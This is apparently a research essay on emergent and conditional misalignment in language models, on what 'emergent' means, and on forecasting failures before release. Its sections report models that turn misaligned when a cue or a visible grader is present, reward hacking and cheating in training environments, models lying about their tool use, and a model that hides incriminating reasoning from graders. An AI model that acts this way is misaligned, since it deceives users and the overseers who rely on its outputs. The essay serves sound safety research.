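The fixes still nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and in most cases they also lowered the rate when the cue was present. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time in a coding context, compared with 25.0% after a little dilution and 0.41% after extensive later training. The coding prompts differed, so this comparison is rough. The clearest exception is the Hitler experiment, where the cue produced a higher rate than the untreated models had shown.

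The experiments also differ from real training in ways that probably make the problem look worse. The researchers mostly trained models on answers written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts (on-policy training). They imitated on-policy training with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers and 21.6% after learning from another model's. With harmless or opposite prompts, the on-policy version gave no misaligned answers. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

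Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Dubiński and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Much of that drop came from the answers in the new examples, which a model had written after reasoning. Training on those answers with the reasoning removed already lowered the rate to 6.3%, so including the reasoning cut the remaining rate by about half. Both results help to explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where training was on-policy and included reasoning.

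Newer remedies need the same scrutiny. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a replacement for inoculation prompts that should leave "fewer surprising backdoors". Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because their models learned most of the coding task, 93% on average, before they became misaligned. But under adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, so stopping early had apparently hidden part of that model's problem. The early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 held up as well as a model trained on secure code.

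### How to find the fault in a deployed model

A developer could look for conditional misalignment by asking a model the same questions with and without a harmless cue, such as a request to format the answer as code. A model with this fault will fail clearly more often with the cue, and will do so on subjects unrelated to the cue. The developer would also need to run the test on a copy of the model from before the suspect training, since some cues might confuse any model. To establish the cause, the developer could retrain the model without the suspect examples and check whether the cue still raises the failure rate.

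Finding the cue is the hard part. Developers can search their own training data for unusual formats and subjects, but outsiders usually can't. Even with the right cue, a tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.41% of the time. Internal measurements might narrow the search. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic-persona feature rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the score on ordinary misalignment tests was still zero. But they already knew which feature to watch, and a developer looking for an unknown fault would not.

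The closest example in a leading model comes from an experiment at Anthropic in August 2026. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude in 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model behaved no worse than ordinary Claude on alignment tests unrelated to cheating or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would help if the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The behaviour was conditional from the start, and no later fix had hidden it.

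Anthropic had a practical reason to run this experiment. It had found faults, such as opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of the environments it was using to train its models, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). Neither the released Claude models nor the experimental model before its special training behaved in a comparably dangerous way. Current models still cheat sometimes, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a new benchmark with 25 scenarios. Such a benchmark doesn't measure whether cheating has spread to other behaviour.

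The incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems may also involve a hidden failure. Anthropic says its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe, and it has since added a test with a misconfigured task that has no permitted solution. The audits may have missed the problem because a fix had hidden it except under certain conditions or, more simply, because no earlier test had put the models in that situation. To find out which, Anthropic would have to run the new test on versions of the models saved before and after each stage of safety training. If one stage had hidden the fault, the models would do better on ordinary tests after that stage but about as badly on the new one.

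## What do people mean when they call a safety failure emergent?

People who call a safety failure emergent may mean that it appeared abruptly as models got larger, that narrow training had broad effects, that it came from interactions between the model, user and product, or just that the developer didn't intend it. A failure can be emergent in some of these senses but not others.

| Use of the word | What the speaker claims | What we should then see | What would count against it |
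|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence with scale | Large models do something that small ones don't, and the small ones gave no warning | No sign of the behaviour in small models, then a sharp rise | Small models already do it occasionally, or a finer measurement of them predicts the rise |
| Emergence from narrow training | Training on one kind of example caused broad behaviour that the examples didn't contain | The behaviour on unrelated subjects, but not after matched control training | The control model does it too, or the behaviour stays close to the training examples |
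| Emergence in the whole system | The failure comes from how model, user and product interact | Parts that pass their tests separately but fail together | The model alone fails just as often on the same input |
| Loose use | The developer did not intend or expect it | Nothing in particular about the model | Evidence that the developer did expect it |

Anthropic's November 2025 paper on models that learned to cheat has "natural emergent misalignment" in its title and uses "emergent" in the narrow-training sense. Ko and Geiping made a claim about a system when they wrote in 2026 that attractor states "emerge" as two models talk. Jason Kwon of OpenAI made the loose claim in different words when he told reporters about new behaviour the company hadn't seen before.

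### Emergence in physics and philosophy

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Large collections of particles have properties that require new concepts and research to understand. For example, physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

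Anderson's argument is about explanation and doesn't imply that large-scale behaviour is unpredictable in general. Anderson mentions that scientists in the mid-19th century could already work out the regularity of crystals, partly from observation.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave a more exact definition, in which a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells grows wildly and settles down after 1,103 steps, and the only known way to find that out is to run the game.

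Weakly emergent states can still follow statistical laws. In the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and usually only a simulation can show whether a particular random starting grid will soon produce one. But running many random grids shows how often gliders appear, which can be used to predict how often they will appear in new grids. Similarly, a developer may have no way to know how a language model will answer a prompt without running it, but can still estimate how often it will fail.

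Nearly everything a language model writes, including its safe replies, is probably weakly emergent by this definition, so the label doesn't distinguish failures from other output. Bedau accepts that the definition is broad and thinks it may even cover a knife's ability to slice bread. Berenstain replies in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a much shorter description captures them, in addition to needing a simulation.

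### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularized the term "emergent" for language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and inferred that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance typically stayed near chance up to some model size, then rose steeply.

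*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example from OpenAI's GPT-3, which came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Yet the models' loss, their average error at predicting text, fell smoothly and predictably with size. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves.

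It is hard to judge how abrupt that jump was, because GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while two models more than twice its size did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. So even a real jump may depend as much on how a model was trained as on its size.

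Ganguli and colleagues also describe surprises that don't involve a sudden jump in ability. Users can type anything, so some of a model's abilities stay unknown until someone enters a suitable prompt. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject, which it had been able to do from the start. Many safety failures after release look like this, and saying they emerged with scale would be misleading.

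A harm can also grow gradually with scale. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that larger models memorise more of their training data and that larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. They add that such risks matter whether or not they meet the definition of emergent.

Few of the failures in earlier sections clearly fit the definition. Sycophancy and safeguards that weaken under pressure both occur in very small models. Misalignment from insecure code is a better candidate, because it is clearest in very large models, but some much smaller ones show it too.

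### Can the choice of metric create the jump?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a model's underlying skill z rises steadily with its size s,

z = a log s + b,

and a benchmark counts an answer as correct only if z is above some threshold. The benchmark score then jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular size, although nothing sudden happened to the skill. Tests that require a long answer to match exactly have a similar effect. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 90% to 95% to 99%, the chance of getting all 50 tokens of an answer right rises from 0.5% to 8% to 61% (assuming that errors are independent).

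When the three researchers plotted the same results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring could make many small improvements look like emergence, and showed on six tasks that the loss was already improving in models that still scored near chance. They called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, and the loss didn't predict the model size at which the score would rise.

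Other researchers object to the smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities, can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the task. On a test with four options per question and evenly spread correct answers, a model that always puts 100% on option A has a Brier error of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option has an error of 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the task. In the paper's measurements, performance on some tasks stays at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and this threshold remains when continuous measures are used.

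Even a smooth curve can be hard to use for prediction. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues show that a multiple-choice score depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. If the right answer stays at 30% while the most likely wrong answer falls from 35% to 25%, the model's top answer can switch from wrong to right.

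Chance in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, which set details such as the network's starting values. On some tasks, the runs at a given size split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on luck. The pattern held even with continuous measures of loss, so scoring thresholds can't fully explain it.

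Averages can also hide real jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found many abrupt changes during training that were not visible in the loss curve for all the data combined. A sudden improvement on a few examples barely changes the overall average, especially if other examples improve at different times.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of research on models' internal workings, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. As of late 2026, it was still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real internal change.

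Whether a safety failure is emergent may not have a simple yes-or-no answer, because behaviour can change suddenly while its internal cause grows slowly. In grokking, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly does well on them. The mechanism that solves new examples was growing gradually inside the model all along. Grokking has been seen mostly in small models trained on narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Barez and colleagues also describe a sharp improvement that came from small changes in many parts of a network.

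To test the metric explanation, *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring models of several sizes with both the original pass mark and a continuous measure. The continuous trend is used to predict the size at which a model will first pass, and that prediction is compared with the observed jump. Suppose the gap to a perfect score halves with each tenfold increase in size, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, and a pass requires a gap below 0.15. All three models fail, but the trend predicts that a model about 2.6 times the size of the largest will pass. If the first pass comes at a very different size, a threshold on a smooth trend is a poor explanation of the jump.

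Almost all of this research concerns abilities such as arithmetic, so it is only indirect evidence about safety failures. A jump that depends on the metric can still matter a great deal. If dangerous instructions work only when every step is right, the exact-match score is the one that tracks the harm, though smoother measures help people anticipate it.

### How a steady risk can look like a sudden breakdown

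Safety in a long conversation involves the same arithmetic as exact-match scoring. Suppose each reply is safe with probability 0.999, whatever came before. The chance that a conversation with 700 replies is wholly safe is

0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

| Replies in the conversation | Each reply 99% safe | Each reply 99.9% safe | Each reply 99.99% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
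| 700 | 0.1% | 49.6% | 93.2% |

A developer who tests the model in the middle column with ten-reply conversations will find 99% of them clean. A user who talks to it for 700 replies has an even chance of seeing at least one failure, and may well report that the model suddenly broke down after hours of good behaviour. But the model is no more likely to fail on the 700th reply than on the first, and a user who has 70 separate ten-reply conversations runs the same total risk.

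The bottom row shows how the same effect can make progress look abrupt. If each new version of a model fails a tenth as often per reply as the last, the share of long conversations with no failures rises from almost none to half to nearly all.

All of this assumes that replies are independent, which is unlikely in a real conversation. Failures may cluster, for instance because a model that has complied once is more likely to comply again. If the average failure rate is still one reply in 1,000 but failures come in runs of ten, a new run starts only about once in 10,000 replies, and about 93% of 700-reply conversations have no failures. The risk may also rise during a conversation. If it increases steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% per reply, only about 25% of 700-reply conversations have no failures.

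Compounding can't fully explain failures in long conversations. If the risk per reply were constant, the share of safe replies would be the same at every point in the conversation. In the experiments on long conversations, that share fell as the conversation went on, most steeply when a simulated user kept pressing. A developer can distinguish compounding from a rising risk per reply by plotting both the failure rate at each position in the conversation and the share of conversations with any failure.

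### Why surprise is not enough

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that researchers use the word "emergence" far too freely. In complexity science, they argue, it means that a system has reorganised so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict what it does. For example, an engineer can model water as a fluid using its pressure and flow, and ignore individual molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

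They list five signs of emergence and say that at least some should be present:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description (scaling)
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, leads to a new organisation (criticality)
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them (compression)
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities (novel bases)
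- abilities from one task help with different tasks (generalisation)

They also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems such as crystals, where simple parts produce complex structure, from "knowledge-in" systems such as brains and language models, which absorb structure from a complex environment. Observing a knowledge-in system's behaviour isn't enough to establish emergence, because training may have built that behaviour piece by piece. An ordinary computer program may suddenly start working when a programmer adds the last missing part, but nobody would call that emergent.

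One of Krakauer and colleagues' closest candidates for emergence is a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board. But a later study suggested that this picture was a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak. They therefore don't count it as an established case.

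The standard is demanding, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that no single definition of emergence is generally accepted. Other researchers can reasonably define the word differently, as Wei and colleagues did. But the strict definition is useful in practice because meeting it requires finding a simpler variable that predicts the behaviour, which a developer could then monitor or change.

When people loosely call a failure emergent, meaning "we didn't expect this," they are describing what the developer knew. That gives no reason to think the failure was abrupt, complex or hard to predict. The claim can also be checked against the record. OpenAI may not have expected the GPT-4o update to be so sycophantic, but it already had a written rule against sycophancy, so it knew about this kind of failure.

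### Broad behaviour from narrow training

"Emergent misalignment" is a more informative use of "emergent" because it makes a claim about generalisation that control experiments can disprove. For example, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved on the standard questions, which rules out training on code in general as the cause of the misalignment.

These experiments also come closer than most to the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The persona feature that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in GPT-4o is a single variable that affects behaviour on many subjects, which looks like the start of such a description.

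It is only a start, because a good simplified variable should make most other details unnecessary. Li, Dai and colleagues found that misaligned models behaved worst on prompts resembling their training examples, so the details of the input still matter. The Assistant Axis has a similar limitation, since a model's particular role matters as well as its position on the axis.

The harmful character came from pretraining, and narrow training only made it more active. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, this is knowledge-in. Researchers were surprised by which examples could activate the character and how widely the effect spread.

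### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers called safety an emergent property long before language models existed. An inspector can establish that a valve is reliable by testing whether it opens and closes as specified. But the same valve can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another, because its safety depends on the plant around it.

An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows how this works. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. A catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.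 No component had broken, and the software had followed its specification.

In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the problem also apparently came from combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone. But those changes interacted during training, and the finished model could flatter a user in reply to a single message, without a long conversation.

Experiments that change one part of a system and leave the model unchanged give better evidence. Cartagena and Teixeira's program for blocking forbidden tool calls made the whole system safer, although the models kept the same flaw.

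Long conversations between a vulnerable person and a chatbot may be another example, if each side reinforces the other. That explanation would be wrong if the model responded just as badly to the same final message without the earlier conversation.

This sense of "emergent" is too easy to apply. Every failure in use involves a model, a user and a product, so a developer can always call the failure a property of the system. The claim becomes useful when someone identifies the interaction and shows that interrupting it prevents the failure. Engineers who treat safety as emergent use the idea to decide which interactions to control, without concluding that accidents are unforeseeable.

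### Where the word adds an explanation

Calling a rare failure "emergent" adds almost nothing. Users see these failures because they send far more requests than testers do. This is neither a jump with model scale, as Wei and colleagues use the term, nor a reorganisation of the system. Bedau's definition might apply, but Bedau's glider example shows why the frequency of failures can still be estimated. Even Schwarzer and Niekum's hardest case, a dangerous type of prompt missing from the test set, is a sampling problem.

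Whether "emergent" is a useful description of a failure in a long conversation depends on the cause. If the risk is the same at every turn, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of turns, which explains the apparent breakdown. If early instructions lose influence, or the model copies its own earlier replies, those mechanisms explain the failure and "emergent" adds nothing. The word is most useful when the user and model push each other toward a state that neither would have reached alone. Even then, "feedback" is more specific, because it suggests a remedy, such as interrupting the exchange.

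Failures under changed conditions mostly look emergent because people expected a model's good behaviour in chat to carry over to tools or other languages. Several rules fitted the training examples, and the model followed one that its developers didn't have in mind. OpenAI's long-running model is harder to classify. It kept trying where earlier models had stopped, and that persistence made an old kind of conflict dangerous, which is close to what Wei and colleagues meant by emergent risk. But OpenAI deliberately built the model to work for long periods, and one comparison with earlier models can't show whether persistence increased gradually or suddenly.

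The word "emergent" is most useful for finding hidden faults, provided it means broad effects from narrow training. A developer who finds bad examples in a model's coding data might otherwise see no point in testing the model on medicine and money, but emergent misalignment gives a reason to do so. The concept doesn't explain why ordinary tests then find nothing wrong. The developer needs the narrower idea of conditional misalignment to explain that, and it implies that the questions about medicine and money should also look like coding tasks.

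Many people have taken "emergent" to mean that nobody could have forecast the behaviour, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) observes about the debate over abilities. Only the definition based on scale implies anything like that, and even Wei and colleagues ruled out only predicting it by simple extrapolation from smaller models. They hoped that a better understanding of emergence would eventually let researchers predict what future models can do.

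## How far can these failures be predicted before release?

A developer might predict that a new model will fail in some way, what kind of failure will occur, how often it will occur, or which conversation it will occur in. Success at one of these predictions is no evidence of success at another.

Developers can easily predict that a model will fail somehow, but that doesn't help them decide what to fix. When OpenAI checked real conversations with GPT-5.4 for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, it found all 20, at rates between about 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies. Even a developer who correctly predicts the failure rate can't tell from it which replies will go wrong or what kind of failure to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models that give misaligned answers equally often on a standard set of eight questions, and finds that they misbehave in different ways.

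### Replaying real conversations

The most thorough public attempt to forecast failures is deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as OpenAI can make it.
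3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Another model labels every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The last step is unusual. Nobody expects a score on deliberately difficult prompts to match the rate in ordinary use, so that rate can't prove the score wrong. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, want safety tests to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

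They tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories covered forbidden or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI learn from their chats.

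### The direction of change

In the best-known result, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a category's real rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused problems before, was correct in 7 of the 13 (54%).

The 13 cases come from three releases and include only forbidden content, since the usual test doesn't cover the other categories. Three of the usual test's six errors were ties, because it found no extremist content from any of the models and so could not predict a direction. Without those three ties, deployment simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the usual test scores 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap than across all 13 cases.

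The 92% also applies only to rates that changed by 1.5 times, and a developer can't know before release which rates those will be. Focusing on large changes is reasonable because missing a small one does little harm. Over all 27 comparisons, though, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times. Among the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times.

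### The rate itself

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to be useful, but some errors were far larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
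| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as forecast. In the last three rows, the rate rose, although it was forecast to fall. Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off sums as web searches, was 21 times as common as predicted.

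Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a comparison with a very simple forecast, that every rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p with

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of replies checked after release and K is the number with the behaviour. A lower loss is better. Deployment simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gives no support to the claim that Williams and colleagues had hoped to confirm.

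This formula gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, so three of them largely decided the result. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on invented facts nearly cancelled out, so without calculator hacking the two methods would have scored about the same. Still, a method that needs hundreds of thousands of new replies ought to beat assuming no change, which needs none.

The paper also gives a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the old rates correlate with the new ones about as well (0.87) as the forecasts do (0.88).

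OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and a revised set on April 20, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The team later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made its own method, deployment simulation, look worse. The method still beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The March forecasts are the only ones completed before release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

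### Why the large errors happened

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. These contain the messages users actually sent it, so any error comes from the simulation.

Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. If it had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and says it has since fixed this.

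OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provides some evidence that these failures can be predicted before release. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.2. But this test covered only forbidden content, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI can now forecast calculator hacking. OpenAI also forecast in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content about as often overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content up by 40% and bad mental-health replies down by about 40%.

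OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making it. It has promised to make such checks a priority. For now, public evidence on the method comes mainly from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect.

### New kinds of failure

The audit in step 3 is meant to catch misbehaviour that nobody thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that the audit would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers examined it afterwards. The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, which fits their prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 replies in 100,000. For that prediction, they assumed that the audit would detect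 anything that appears at least ten times.

Prediction also requires someone to recognise the behaviour as a failure. GPT-4o's sycophancy was so common in April 2025 that replayed conversations would have contained many examples, but OpenAI would still have needed to count flattery as misbehaviour. Even the 2026 study doesn't include sycophancy among its 20 categories.

Simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one failure. Forecasts based on the most dangerous test prompts can cover rarer failures, but they too assume that later requests come from the same source as the test prompts.

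Replaying more conversations wouldn't help predict failures that come from new abilities, because the conversations come from people using an older model, who mostly ask for things that model can do. OpenAI's model for very long tasks caused trouble by persisting where earlier models had stopped, and a sample of the earlier models' sessions would contain few situations that test such persistence.

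Each replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how the new model would have changed the rest of the conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. That result may hold on average but not for the few very long conversations where user and model influence each other most.

### Agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose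 the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which graders often rely on to recognise deception. Part of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better aligned, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

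### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

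*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although none of the original chats could have contained it. But the margin of error was very wide, with 95% of the forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

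The forecasts were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put those errors at about 37 times the size of the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all forms of misalignment, so the finding that these forecasts were worse is more reliable than the size of the gap. WildChat is also a poor guide to long tasks and tool use, since about two-thirds of the chats they used have no more than two user messages.

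An outside auditor could therefore use public data to estimate which chat failures are common and which models have more of them. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, so not having access to the reasoning is a smaller obstacle than not having recent conversations.

### The result that researchers did not expect

Deployment simulation needs a finished model, but with emergent misalignment, a developer would prefer to know before training whether a set of examples will cause broad harm.

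In 2025, researchers were poor at predicting these failures. Before publishing its work on insecure code, Owain Evans's team asked other people to predict the result without revealing it. Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that people in this "little survey" did not expect the result. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by other researchers, treats the survey as evidence of an "alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment.

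The survey is good evidence that the field had no working theory of how such training would generalise, but it does little to show that such a theory is impossible. It was small, and the researchers already knew that their result was surprising when they ran it. It also concerned the kind of failure rather than its frequency. Once the model existed, anybody could estimate how often it gave misaligned answers by asking it questions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) left open how to "systematically predict and avoid" the effect.

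### Reading the training data

Persona vectors were an early attempt at such predictions. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy:

v = mean(activations for replies with the trait) − mean(activations for replies without it).

The direction v is built much like the Assistant Axis, but for one trait instead of the whole assistant character. To screen a dataset, a developer compares each training reply with the model's own reply to the same prompt and averages the difference along v. If the training replies lie much further toward malice than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model more malicious.

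*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises two parts of this work. Runjin Chen's team found a strong correlation between how far training had moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They also proposed using the vectors to screen data before training. Only the screening is a forecast, because the correlation is measured in a model that has already changed. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that the vectors can identify training data that will produce a given persona, and that adding an estimate of each example's effect on the model makes this more accurate. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes how developers can also steer the model along the vector during training to weaken the training's push toward the trait.

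A developer has to choose which trait to screen for in advance, which is a serious limitation. Evans describes training a model to answer with 19th-century bird names. The model then sometimes behaved as if it lived in that century, naming the telegraph as a recent invention and expressing dated views about women. The team found this by accident. A developer screening the same data for malice or sycophancy would have had no reason to build a vector for behaving as if it were the 19th century.

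### Newer forecasts from training data

Several studies in 2026 tried to improve on this. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicts hidden changes without training the model. On one task, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings predicted 0%. The method correctly predicted a change but badly underestimated its size. In most comparisons, it took between a tenth and a fifth of the computing time of a training run.

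Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the first training update on insecure code moved a model further toward broad misalignment than the first update on the same code presented as teaching material. That first update also predicted the model's movement over the next 375 updates. A developer could use this as an early warning, but only after deciding which kind of misalignment to measure.

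Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such predictions in *Alignment Forecasting*. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and reward hacking. A forecaster estimated the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure clearly more common. The test used the five strongest models, with datasets that the forecasting method had not learned from.

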